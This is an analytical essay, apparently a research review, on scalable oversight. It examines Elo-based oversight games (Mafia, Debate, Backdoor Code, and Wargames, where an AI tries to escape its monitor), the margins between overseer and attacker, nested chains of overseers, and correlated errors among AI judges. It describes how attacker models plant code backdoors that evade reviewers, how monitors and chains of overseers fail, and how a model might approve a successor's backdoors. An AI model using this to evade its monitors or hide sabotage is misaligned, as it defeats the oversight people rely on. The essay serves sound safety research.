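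The distance between those plateaus means little, though. No finite lead corresponds to a 100% chance of winning, so if the best first players never lose, the data put no upper limit on their rating. Some models at the low end of the scale also didn't fit the first player's curve. Engels and colleagues suspect that the general ratings are the cause, because Arena's voters may favour a model for its manner rather than its intelligence. The game is also a well-known puzzle, and a model that remembers the solution needs only a few lines of code. The results are good evidence that the curve can have this shape, but weak evidence that it does in games of deception and detection.

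### The overseer's margin

When both sides are on the rising part of their curves, two straight lines are enough to predict who wins. Choose a reference point g₀ on the scale of general ratings. Let G₀ and H₀ be the overseer's and attacker's game ratings when both have general rating g₀, and let m_G and m_H be their slopes. At general rating g, the overseer's game rating is G₀ + m_G(g − g₀). An attacker whose general rating is d points higher has game rating H₀ + m_H(g + d − g₀). Subtracting the second from the first, and writing A for the starting advantage G₀ − H₀, gives the overseer's margin:

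M = A + (m_G − m_H)(g − g₀) − m_H d

The overseer's chance of winning is then 1 / (1 + 10^(−M/400)). Engels and colleagues describe the same lines with slightly different variables, which suit their study of chains of overseers.

The last term, m_H d, is how much the capability gap reduces the overseer's margin. It depends on the attacker's slope, m_H, and the size of the gap, d, but not on the overseer's slope. If m_H is 0.5, an attacker 200 points more capable in general reduces the overseer's margin by 100 points. If m_H is zero, the gap doesn't reduce the margin, however wide it is.

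The middle term covers the case where both sides improve by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant. The margin then grows if the overseer's slope is steeper and shrinks if the attacker's is. The two may also improve at different speeds, in which case the margin grows only if m_G times the overseer's gain exceeds m_H times the attacker's gain. With m_G = 1 and m_H = 0.75, the margin grows when both gain equally, but it falls by 50 points if the attacker gains 200 points while the overseer gains 100. A human overseer is the extreme case, because people don't become more capable each time a new model comes out. Without better tools, a person loses m_H points of margin for every point the attacker gains.

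Two invented games, both with g₀ = 1200, show how differently the terms can combine. In the "head start" game, the overseer starts 200 points ahead but improves half as fast as the attacker (A = 200, m_G = 0.5, m_H = 1). In the "late bloomer" game, the overseer starts 100 points behind but improves four times as fast as the attacker (A = −100, m_G = 1, m_H = 0.25).

| General ratings | Head start: margin | Overseer wins | Late bloomer: margin | Overseer wins |
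|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1200, attacker 1300 | +100 | 64% | −125 | 33% |
| Overseer 1600, attacker 1700 | −100 | 36% | +175 | 73% |
| Overseer 1600, attacker 2000 | −400 | 9% | +100 | 64% |

In the second row, the head-start margin is 200 − 0.5 × 400 − 1 × 100 = −100, and the late-bloomer margin is −100 + 0.75 × 400 − 0.25 × 100 = 175. Someone who tested only models around 1200 would choose the head-start game, but a few generations later the late-bloomer game has the larger margin. The gap is 100 points in the first two rows for both games, so the reversal comes entirely from the difference in slopes.

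The starting advantage also depends on the level of general ability chosen as the reference point, unless the slopes are equal. At 1600 instead of 1200, it is zero in the head-start game and 200 points in the late-bloomer game. A claim that a task "favours the overseer" is therefore incomplete without the reference point.

The formula stops working at the plateaus. Once the attacker reaches saturation, widening the gap no longer reduces the overseer's margin. If the overseer reaches saturation while the attacker is still improving, the margin falls with nothing to offset it. A flat slope for attackers is reassuring only if they can already play the game competently. Attackers too weak to play at all also have a slope of zero, but it may turn steep as soon as a model passes the threshold.

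### Chat votes as a measure of general ability

The general rating is probably the weakest part of the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, which prevents people from voting for a famous name. But the score still measures which answers visitors like, and they may like an answer for its length or layout.

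LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, found that these preferences mattered a good deal. When it adjusted the scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Developers can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025, the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its submitted version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised an undisclosed policy that let developers test several private variants and withdraw scores selectively. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high by luck alone. The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*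 that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Equal access doesn't remove the bias from picking the best score, though it may be fair to developers.

Errors of this kind make the best-fitting line too flat, because they place some models too far right on the chart and others too far left, for reasons unrelated to how the models play the game. The overseers' line and the attackers' line are fitted to the same models, so both should flatten by about the same proportion. A finding about which slope is steeper may well still hold, but the measured effect of a capability gap will tend to be too small.

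Another problem is that by 2026 the scores barely separated the leading models. Arena, as the site is now called, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, although Fable 5 came out four months later and cost twice as much to use. A one-point lead means winning 50.1% of the time, so the model of oversight would predict nearly identical play from the two in every role and every game. In LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a copy of the scores from autumn 2026, the top 25 entries lay between 1480 and 1528, so the first would be expected to win only 57% of votes against the last. It seems likely that these models still differ in ways relevant to oversight, and that visitors to a chat site can no longer see much of the difference.

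Engels and colleagues tested models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so these newer models all fall outside the range their lines cover. Extending the lines upwards is risky even if they are straight, because a point near 1500 may represent a much larger step in ability than a point near 1200. The scale has also changed. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena changed how it weights votes in July 2025, added a filter against erratic voters that September, and in May 2026 added votes from a new source and corrected for two biases in them. Most of these changes are improvements, but a rating of 1377 from early 2025 doesn't mean quite the same as a rating of 1377 now.

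Researchers could instead use a measure based on benchmark results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.3. The index doesn't depend on the voters' tastes, but it is still one number, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they read code or tell lies. For a game about reviewing code, a coding score would probably predict how well a model plays better than any general score, but slopes from games that use different scores can't be compared.

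### Straight lines and relative scales

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the straight middle section is a simplification. Their models span 274 points of general rating, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also fits a straight line to Elo ratings, but against the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. That result relates skill at one task to compute, and is no reason to expect a straight line between general ability and skill at deception.

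Extra effort can raise a rating as much as extra ability can. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use extra computation, notes that independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. If one player makes ten attempts at a task and an equally able player makes one, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best. The player with ten attempts therefore wins with odds of 10 to 1, which is a 400-point lead. At a slope of 1, an attacker that can make ten attempts and recognise its best one gains as much as it would from a 400-point rise in general rating. Slopes are therefore comparable only if researchers hold constant how many attempts each side gets and how long it may think.

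Ratings are also only relative. Adding 100 points to every rating in a game changes no prediction, so an overseer rated 900 in one game isn't necessarily better than an overseer rated 800 in another. The shift doesn't change the starting advantage or the slopes, because the researchers fit overseers and attackers together and any constant cancels out. Comparing ratings from separate fits requires a common reference point. The reinforcement learning study uses an agent that acts at random and subtracts its rating from the others, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for oversight games.

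The measured slopes also depend on who judges which side won. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that a fixed judge or attacker may find a smaller share of failures as models get stronger, which biases measured growth rates downwards. If another model judges an oversight game, it might miss some of a strong attacker's wins, making the attacker's slope look flatter than it is. The paper suggests measuring the trend twice, once with a fixed evaluator and once with evaluators that improve along with the models, and attributing the difference to the evaluator.

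## What did the four measured games show about who gains more from greater ability?

After Counting-to-21, Engels and colleagues measured the overseer's and the attacker's slopes in four games of deception and detection, which they ran between February and April 2025. Fourteen models played Mafia and Backdoor Code, and 13 of them played Debate and Wargames. The weakest model was Llama-3.2-3B, with a general rating of 1103, and the strongest was a version of ChatGPT-4o, at 1377. With that gap, the stronger model should win about 83% of chat votes against the weaker one.

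| Game | Overseer | Attacker | As general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One Mafia member | Both improve, the overseer faster |
| Debate | Judge | Two debaters | The judge improves, the debaters stay flat |
| Backdoor Code | Code reviewer | Programmer hiding a flaw | Both improve, the attacker faster |
| Wargames | Monitor | AI trying to escape | The monitor improves, the AI stays mostly flat |

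In three of the four games, the overseer gained more from greater ability than the attacker did. The paper plots the fitted lines but doesn't print their slopes, so we can tell which side gained more but not the growth rates. The results are encouraging, but the slopes measure quite different things from one game to the next, and some depend heavily on the game's rules.

### Mafia

In this version of the party game Mafia, five villagers play against one Mafia member, whose identity they don't know. Each night, the Mafia member secretly eliminates a villager. Each day, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins once only one villager is left. One model plays all five villagers, and the same model or another one plays the Mafia member.

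Both roles improved roughly linearly with general rating, but the villagers gained more per rating point. Engels and colleagues conclude that greater general ability helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving.

The number of players may explain part of this. Five overseers face one attacker, and when the overseer's model improves, all five improve. If five independent voters decide between two options by simple majority and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. Each voter has gained 77 Elo points but the group has gained 151, so voting has roughly doubled the slope. Villagers in Mafia talk to each other and choose among several suspects, so the effect won't be exactly this large, but it works in the same direction.

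A developer can also use this effect by running five copies of an overseer instead of one. However, copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, in which case a majority vote adds much less. The experiment doesn't show how steep the slope would be for a single villager.

The rules also largely determine the starting position. If every vote eliminates someone, the villagers get two votes before they lose. Suppose all the players vote at random and the game opens with a night. The first vote has a 1-in-5 chance of removing the Mafia member and the second has a 1-in-3 chance, so the villagers win 47% of games. If the game opens with a day, they win 38%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that random players almost never win the games other than Debate. Two more villagers would give the group a third vote and raise the 47% to 54%. Engels and colleagues tested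 only one configuration, and they warn that more Mafia members, extra roles or players of mixed ability could change the results considerably. They also don't report how many games they ran.

The villagers also differ from real overseers in knowing that exactly one player is guilty. A company's code reviewer usually doesn't know whether there is an attacker, and faces consequences for accusing honest colleagues. The villagers have little evidence except what the players say and how they vote. Mafia therefore tests lie detection under favourable conditions, and has little bearing on tasks where the overseer can check the work itself.

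### Debate

The Debate game follows the design of Kenton and colleagues. The judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct answer from the two that the debaters defend. The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges to accept wrong answers. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests a specialised overseer might remain effective even against extremely persuasive agents.

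That reading goes beyond what the experiment shows. The same model plays both debaters, and one of them argues for the truth. The game counts the two as a single attacker that wins only if the judge picks the wrong answer, so half of the attacker's effort works against it. If a stronger model is 150 points more persuasive, both debaters gain 150 points and the difference between them is still zero. The researchers say they would expect a flat line from an adversarial format.

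The flat line is some evidence that skilful argument doesn't help falsehood more than truth, because if it did, the debaters' rating would have risen. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers noted that some of the fitted slopes across the four games were slightly negative, and they treated these as flat lines with noise. If the slope in Debate were really negative, stronger debaters would make the judge more accurate, which would be excellent news.

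But a flat line is weak evidence of how a judge would fare against a persuasive liar whose opponent is weaker or absent. To test this, researchers would have to let a strong model argue for the wrong answer against a weaker honest one, and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy fell as the gap in ability grew. The game also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and that models may argue some positions better than others for reasons unrelated to truth.

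It is also unclear why the judge's rating rises with capability. A more capable judge may be better at weighing arguments, or it may know more of the answers. TruthfulQA's questions are about general knowledge, so a strong judge could often answer correctly without reading the debate. The ratings are based only on the final verdicts, so they can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters because only skill at weighing arguments will help when the attacker knows things that no overseer knows.

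The researchers repeated the game with three other sets of questions. The pattern was similar to TruthfulQA's on QuALITY, the reading test, and PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the judges' line was mostly flat as well. A flat line for judges could mean that even weak judges were already doing as well as the questions allowed, or that general ability didn't help with whatever made the questions hard. In either case, changing only the questions changed the overseer's slope, so a slope measured on one set of questions reflects those questions as much as it does debate.

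The starting position in Debate can't be compared with those in the other games either. An overseer who wins half the time in Backdoor Code has stopped half of the attacks, but one who wins half the time in Debate has contributed nothing, because a judge who tosses a coin would get the same result.

### Backdoor Code

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to work that AI systems already do. The attacker receives a competition-level Python program and has to change it so that it gives a wrong answer on one input of the attacker's choice. The attacker wins only if it meets three conditions:

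- The altered program passes the original tests, which the attacker can't see.
- The program really does give a wrong answer on the chosen input.
- The overseer, who reads the program without its comments, doesn't flag it as malicious.

The overseer gives five verdicts on each program, and the majority counts.

At equal general ability, the overseers started well ahead. Even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. But the attackers' performance improved faster with general ability, so the overseers' lead shrank as models became more capable. The invented "head start" game has the same pattern, and there the overseer eventually falls behind. If both trends stayed linear, a future model would be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

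Engels and colleagues found that the attackers' gains came from better programming rather than better concealment. They counted how many working backdoors each model produced, meaning those that met the first two conditions, and measured how often these escaped detection. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but each one was no more likely to get past the overseer.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a weak attacker's backdoors work 20% of the time and a strong attacker's work 60% of the time, and the overseer misses half of each attacker's working backdoors. The weak attacker wins 10% of its games and the strong one wins 30%. The overseer's lead drops from 382 points against the weak attacker to 147 against the strong one, even though both attackers are equally good at deception.

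An attacker that improves only in this way reaches a limit once all of its backdoors work. It then wins as often as the overseer misses one, which in the example is half the time, so it can match the overseer but not beat it. The steep slope in Backdoor Code may therefore flatten before the lines cross, in which case extending the line would overstate how well future attackers will do.

This depends on whether deception stays flat for stronger models, and there is little evidence that it does. The researchers measured it against only one overseer, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the weaker models' evasion rates are less certain because those models produced fewer working backdoors. Effective deception was also already possible in early 2025, when one of ChatGPT-4o's backdoors evaded all but three of the overseers. Models from late 2026 are much better programmers and would presumably fail the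 first two conditions far less often, so their results would depend almost entirely on the third condition. The 2025 slope is very weak evidence about that condition.

Part of the overseer's starting advantage comes from the hidden tests, which eliminate many bad attempts before the overseer's judgment matters. This part is still useful in practice, since a developer can keep a set of tests secret too. But a real attacker might have time to test its own work and submit only backdoors that function, and being a mediocre programmer would then hurt it less.

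Engels and colleagues concede that these backdoors are simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. A human reviewer might therefore start even further ahead than the models did. The attacker would probably have an easier time in a large codebase, where a change in one place can alter what happens in another.

### Wargames

In Wargames, a fictional company is close to developing artificial general intelligence, and its most advanced AI wants to escape. The attacker plays this AI, and the overseer plays the system that monitors it. The game lasts five simulated months. Every month, each player sends a list of five actions to a narrator, which is always Gemini 2.0 Flash. The narrator decides what happens and tells each player about the events they would know of. After the fifth month, it declares whether the AI has escaped.

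More capable monitors won more often, but the attackers' rating stayed mostly constant. Each pair of models played 50 games, so each model played 650 games in each role. With that many games, chance shifts a rating by only about 14 points. The larger uncertainty is what the narrator was rewarding.

The narrator was instructed to follow the players' plans faithfully, add no details of its own and let vague plans fail, but it didn't always comply. A scientist with the same invented name appeared in 12% of the transcripts, and Engels and colleagues traced her to a character on a chatbot site. A narrator that keeps reusing the same stories will make it harder to tell an ingenious plan from an ordinary one.

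Blurring alone can't explain the result, though. If the narrator decided half the games by tossing a coin, a player who would otherwise win 80% of games would win 65%, and a 241-point lead would shrink to 108. But this would flatten both lines, and the monitors' line rose clearly, so something must have held back the attackers in particular.

The researchers suggest that the attackers all used similar strategies. They had a model rate how strongly each attacker relied on eight general approaches, and the ratings were similar for weak and strong attackers. However, the model based its ratings on the narrator's summaries of the games, so some of the similarity may come from how the narrator tells a story.

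A fixed narrator can also flatten the attackers' line by failing to recognise plans cleverer than any it could produce. This was probably a minor problem in 2025, because ChatGPT-4o was the only player with a higher general rating than the narrator. It would matter more if much stronger models played with the same narrator.

The monitor's task was also easier than a real monitor's in one respect. Every participant reads an introduction that describes the AI's hidden wish to escape, so the monitor never has to work out whether the AI can be trusted. Working that out is the hardest part of overseeing a system that behaves well while someone is watching. The game measures skill at writing precautions that a third model finds convincing. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, describing an escape is also very different from carrying one out.

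Of the four results, this one seems the least informative about real oversight. The company can't ask a narrator whether its precautions worked.

### Attackers that only follow instructions

In all four games, the researchers prompted models to act as attackers. They would have preferred to train some models to behave adversarially, but many were proprietary and couldn't be fine-tuned. They warn that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial system could do.

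Reluctance to play the attacker affects the slopes only if it affects some models more than others, which is quite possible. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames at all, and other models may have played the attacker half-heartedly without refusing. Suppose greater ability raises an attacker's rating by 100 points over the range tested, but more capable models also hold back more and lose 80 of those points. The measured line would then be almost flat, although a system with aims of its own would gain the full 100.

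Developers train models to be helpful and honest, and the overseer's job of looking for bugs or liars is consistent with that training. Holding back therefore mainly affects the attacker's line, and if more able models hold back more, the games look better for the overseer than they are. The effect is less clear in Debate, because reluctance to argue for a falsehood would weaken only one of the two debaters.

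### The two design rules

Engels and colleagues use these results to draw two rules for designing oversight games. The overseer should start with a higher game rating than an attacker of equal general ability. The overseer's slope should also be steep and the attacker's shallow, so that progress in AI helps the overseer more.

Both rules follow from the formula for the overseer's margin, so they would be true whatever the four games had shown. The formula also shows that the parts of the second rule aren't equally important. A shallow attacker slope helps every overseer, but a steep overseer slope doesn't help a human reviewer who has no better tools. Someone who could change only one slope should therefore usually change the attacker's.

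The experiments can help with two other questions, whether real tasks have these properties and whether a designer can create them. The games offer modest evidence that real tasks do have them. Mafia, Debate and Wargames satisfy the second rule. Backdoor Code breaks it, and is also the only game in which the researchers report a clear head start for the overseer. The three-to-one count in overseers' favor means little, because nobody chose the games as a representative sample of the work AI systems do, and Backdoor Code is the game most like that work.

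The games provide only weak evidence on the second question. They differ in almost every respect, including the number of players, the kind of evidence available and who decides the winner, so when one game has a steeper slope than another, we can't tell which difference is responsible. The most plausible candidates are an opponent who argues the other side, as in Debate, and tests that the attacker can't see, as in Backdoor Code. Both would make sense outside a game. The number of villagers in Mafia probably matters as well.

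We would learn more from comparisons that change one feature at a time. Researchers could play Mafia with three, five and seven villagers, pair a strong liar with a weaker honest debater, score only the backdoors that work, or run the same Wargames with several narrators. Engels and colleagues give realism a higher priority and want to see the method applied to RLHF, fine-tuning and AI control, which is the attempt to keep a model from doing harm even if it is working against its developers.

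The four sets of debate questions are the closest the paper comes to a comparison of this kind, and the results are a reason to be wary of general claims. Most of the judges' gains from greater ability on TruthfulQA disappeared on BoolQ. A developer who wants to know whether a particular review task favours the overseer will have to measure that task.

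## Can a chain of overseers close a large capability gap?

When greater ability helps attackers a lot, an overseer is likely to lose to a much stronger attacker. Developers could try to avoid such mismatches with a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and researchers at Google DeepMind call it bootstrapping.

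### Every step has to succeed

Suppose developers trust a model with a general rating of 1200 and want to use one rated 1700. The trusted model could oversee the stronger one directly, across a gap of 500 points. In a two-step chain, the 1200 model first oversees a model rated 1450. If the 1200 model wins, the developers trust the 1450 model and have it oversee the 1700 model, so each step spans 250 points. In general, n equal steps divide a total gap D into gaps of D/n.

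If an overseer loses at any step, an untrustworthy model becomes the next overseer and can approve whatever it likes. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pⱼ is the overseer's chance of winning step j, which depends on its margin at that step. Shorter steps raise each pⱼ but add more factors. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time.

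A chain of overseers fails if any one step fails, unlike a set of backup safeguards, where one working safeguard is enough to prevent a disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in only one of 10 billion cases. A chain of ten independent steps with the same failure rate would fail 65% of the time.

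### A worked case with equal slopes

The calculation is simplest when both slopes are 1. The overseer's starting advantage A is then the same at every level of ability, and its margin at every step is A − D/n. The chain's chance of success is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Engels and colleagues describe a game by how far the target attacker's game rating exceeds the starting overseer's. With slopes of 1, this lead is D − A, the general capability gap minus the overseer's advantage at equal ability. If the general gap is 500 points and the attacker leads by 300, the attacker would trail an overseer of equal ability by 200 points.

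| Total gap D | Attacker's lead | Starting advantage A | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 15% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| 500 | −100 | 600 | 64% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| 300 | 500 | −200 | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

In the first row, a single overseer has a margin of 200 − 500 = −300 and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each margin is 200 − 250 = −50, so each overseer wins 43% of the time and both win 18% of the time. With three steps, each overseer wins 55% of the time, but all three win only 16% of the time. The best chain, with two steps, succeeds only about 3 percentage points more often than a single overseer and still fails 82% of the time.

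In the second row, the starting overseer is 100 points ahead of the target attacker. A chain cuts the risk of failure from 36% to 21%, and the number of steps makes little difference once there are at least two. In the third row, the overseer would lose to an attacker of equal ability, and every extra step raises the risk of failure.

Engels and colleagues also report that, for a fixed lead in the game, a wider gap in general ability makes oversight easier. If the gap in the first row widens to 1,000 points while the attacker's lead stays at 300, the best chain has six steps and succeeds 76% of the time instead of 18%. But a model that needs 1,000 points of extra general ability to get 300 points ahead must be very bad at the attacker's role, and the starting advantage has risen from 200 to 700. Making the attacker more capable in the same game would still lower the overseer's chance of success.

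### When a chain helps

With equal slopes, a chain can help only if the overseer would be the favourite against an attacker of equal ability. Suppose instead that the two would be evenly matched. Across a gap of 400 points, a single overseer then faces odds of 10 to 1 against and wins 9.1% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each overseer wins 24% of the time. Both overseers win 5.8% of the time and both attackers win 57.7% of the time, so the odds between those two outcomes are still 10 to 1. But the chain succeeds only if both overseers win, so it also fails in the remaining 36.5% of cases, where each side wins one step.

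For the general proof, let a = 10^(−A/400) be the odds against the overseer at equal ability, and let b = 10^(D/400) be the factor by which the full gap multiplies those odds. A single step succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + ab), and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + a·b^(1/n))ⁿ. The chain's denominator expands to 1 + aⁿb plus other positive terms. If the overseer isn't the favourite at equal ability, a is at least 1, so aⁿb is at least ab. The chain's denominator is then larger than the single step's, so the chain is less likely to succeed.

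Even for the favourite, a second step raises the chance of success only if b is greater than 4/(1 − a)², by the same algebra. With a starting advantage of 100 points, the total gap has to exceed about 528 points, and with an advantage of 200, about 373. If the gap is below 241 points, a single step is best however large the advantage.

If the slopes differ, the overseer's advantage changes along the chain. In Engels and colleagues' numerical results, the boundary then lies roughly where the overseer's advantage at equal ability averages zero over the chain.

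### The best number of steps

When overseers rarely lose, the chain's total risk is close to the sum of the risks at each step, or n × a × b^(1/n). Minimising this over n gives the limiting formula that Engels and colleagues derive for games with a very large starting advantage:

n* = D × ln(10) / 400

This is about one step for every 174 points of general rating. A gap of that size multiplies the odds against the overseer by e, about 2.7. For a total gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and nine is best in the numerical search. For the 500-point gap in the table, it gives 2.9, which matches the best number in the second row, three. The formula overestimates the best number when the advantage is modest, as in the first row, where two steps are best.

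A chain is most useful when the gap is wide and the overseer's advantage is already large. Suppose developers want the chain to fail at most once in 100,000 runs. Across a gap of 400 points, a single overseer needs a starting advantage of 2,400 points, and a two-step chain needs about 2,320, only slightly less. Across 1,000 points, a single overseer needs 3,000, while a six-step chain needs about 2,480. Even then, each overseer would have to beat an equally capable attacker more than 99.9999% of the time, and the chain can't create that advantage.

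Engels and colleagues consider only chains with equal steps, which are best when the slopes are equal. Uneven steps might do better when the slopes differ, so the researchers describe their estimates as lower bounds on what a chain could achieve.

### Estimates for the four games

In 2025, Engels and colleagues applied the method to the lines they had fitted to their four games. They estimated how often the best chain would succeed against an attacker whose general capability was 400 points higher than the starting overseer's.

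| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figures vary slightly between versions of the paper, and one version gives 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

Wargames has the lowest estimate because its attackers started far ahead, even though its monitors gained more from greater ability than the attackers did. Engels and colleagues note that escape rates were high overall. Gaining a lot from greater ability helps overseers only from the second step onwards, after a more capable model has taken over as overseer, because the starting overseer has to win the first step with the ability it already has.

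In the invented "late bloomer" game, where the overseer starts behind but improves faster, adding a second step lowers the chance of success. Across a total gap of 400 points from the reference point, a single step succeeds 24% of the time. In a two-step chain, the first overseer wins 30% of the time and the second, which has caught up, wins half the time, so the chain succeeds only 15% of the time.

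When the attackers' line is flat, a slightly stronger attacker plays as well as a much stronger one, so shorter steps don't make even the first step easier. The attackers' lines in Debate and Wargames were nearly flat, so the estimates for those games should be close to the starting overseer's ordinary win rate.

That also explains Debate's figure, which is high only compared with the others. The best chain's 51.7% is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The table therefore doesn't show that debate is five times as safe as code review.

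The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. Attackers never won much more than half the time in the experiment, so most of the drop to 10% comes from extending their steep line beyond the data. That line may flatten once nearly all their backdoors work.

Engels and colleagues found that a two-step chain is best for Backdoor Code over a middle range of gaps, which they call a "Goldilocks zone". At low levels of ability, a chain is worthwhile because the overseers start ahead. Over a wider range, the attackers catch up and a single step is best again.

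### What the estimates take for granted

The 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models tested, and the estimates assume the lines stay straight, with no plateau. By autumn 2026, the leading models on Arena were rated around 1500, about 400 points above the weakest model in the 2025 experiment. Researchers could now test a gap of this size directly, although changes to the rating scale would make the comparison less precise.

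The product formula treats the steps as independent, but dependence between them can't lower the chain's success rate much if each step is reliable. In the best chain in the second row of the earlier table, each of three overseers wins 92% of the time. If their results are independent, the chain succeeds 79% of the time. If all three always win or lose together, it succeeds 92% of the time, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs. In the worst case, where no two ever lose in the same run, it still succeeds 77% of the time.

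A more serious problem is that win rates from separate games may not apply inside a chain at all. The formula assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once its overseer has won a game against it. But an overseer wins Backdoor Code by catching a model that planted a backdoor, and that model shouldn't become an overseer. The developers would have to retrain or replace it, and the game doesn't measure how well that would work.

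The overseer must also be able to approve a good model. Under the game's definition of a win, a reviewer who flagged every program would always win, but a chain of such reviewers would never approve a model. A model that deserves approval on one task also may not deserve it on others. For example, a model can write honest code because it has no reason to do otherwise, but still approve its successor's backdoors if it has a reason to.

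Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single steps and that errors might compound or shrink along a real chain. There is some evidence that errors can shrink, at least when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of small models and 15 language tasks. On average, the stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. A stronger model can use its own knowledge to correct a supervisor's honest mistakes, but a model with other aims would have no reason to do so.

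### Shared blind spots

The stronger models learned most on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. This is a problem for chains, because short steps pair models of similar ability, and much evidence suggests that such models make similar mistakes.

To measure this, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Within each group, they compared each model's answers with those of models from other developers. Their similarity measure is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree perfectly. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the more capable models had more of their mistakes in common.

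Models also graded models similar to themselves too leniently. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Those models are old now, but newer ones share mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from one benchmark. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

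These correlations affect how long a chain's steps should be. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 8% of questions, and an overseer answers the same questions and objects whenever their answers differ.

| Overseer | Its own error rate | Correlation with the strong model | Share of strong model's errors it objects to | Share of its objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 8% | 0.56 | 40% | 50% |
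| Much weaker | 34% | 0.07 | 55% | 13% |

The weaker overseer catches more errors because its mistakes are so different. It also objects to about a third of the correct answers, so someone has to investigate seven false alarms for every real error. If investigation takes little effort, one long step might be safer than several short ones, although the ratings suggest the opposite when the starting advantage is large. However, this comparison makes the weaker overseer look better than it should, because neither overseer reads the strong model's reasoning. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, checkers did read it, and weak ones missed most of the errors in strong models' solutions.

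*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), unlike some other studies, found that frontier models made mostly different mistakes when checking AI agents' work. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, and each model tended to make particular kinds of error. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. Overlaps of this size can still be well above chance, since two independent checkers that each err 10% of the time share only about 5% of the cases in which at least one of them errs. But the result suggests that the correlation between models' errors depends heavily on the task, and may be weaker in long, open-ended work than in choosing between two responses.

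It is also unclear whether using overseers from other companies avoids shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which would make a chain of one company's successive models a poor choice. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Mixing companies is probably still worthwhile, since it has little downside, but developers shouldn't assume that it makes errors independent.

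### Several overseers at each step

A panel of overseers at every step could strengthen a chain, but the gain depends on how independent their errors are. Dung and Mai describe the worst case, in which ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time always fail together, so the risk remains 10%.

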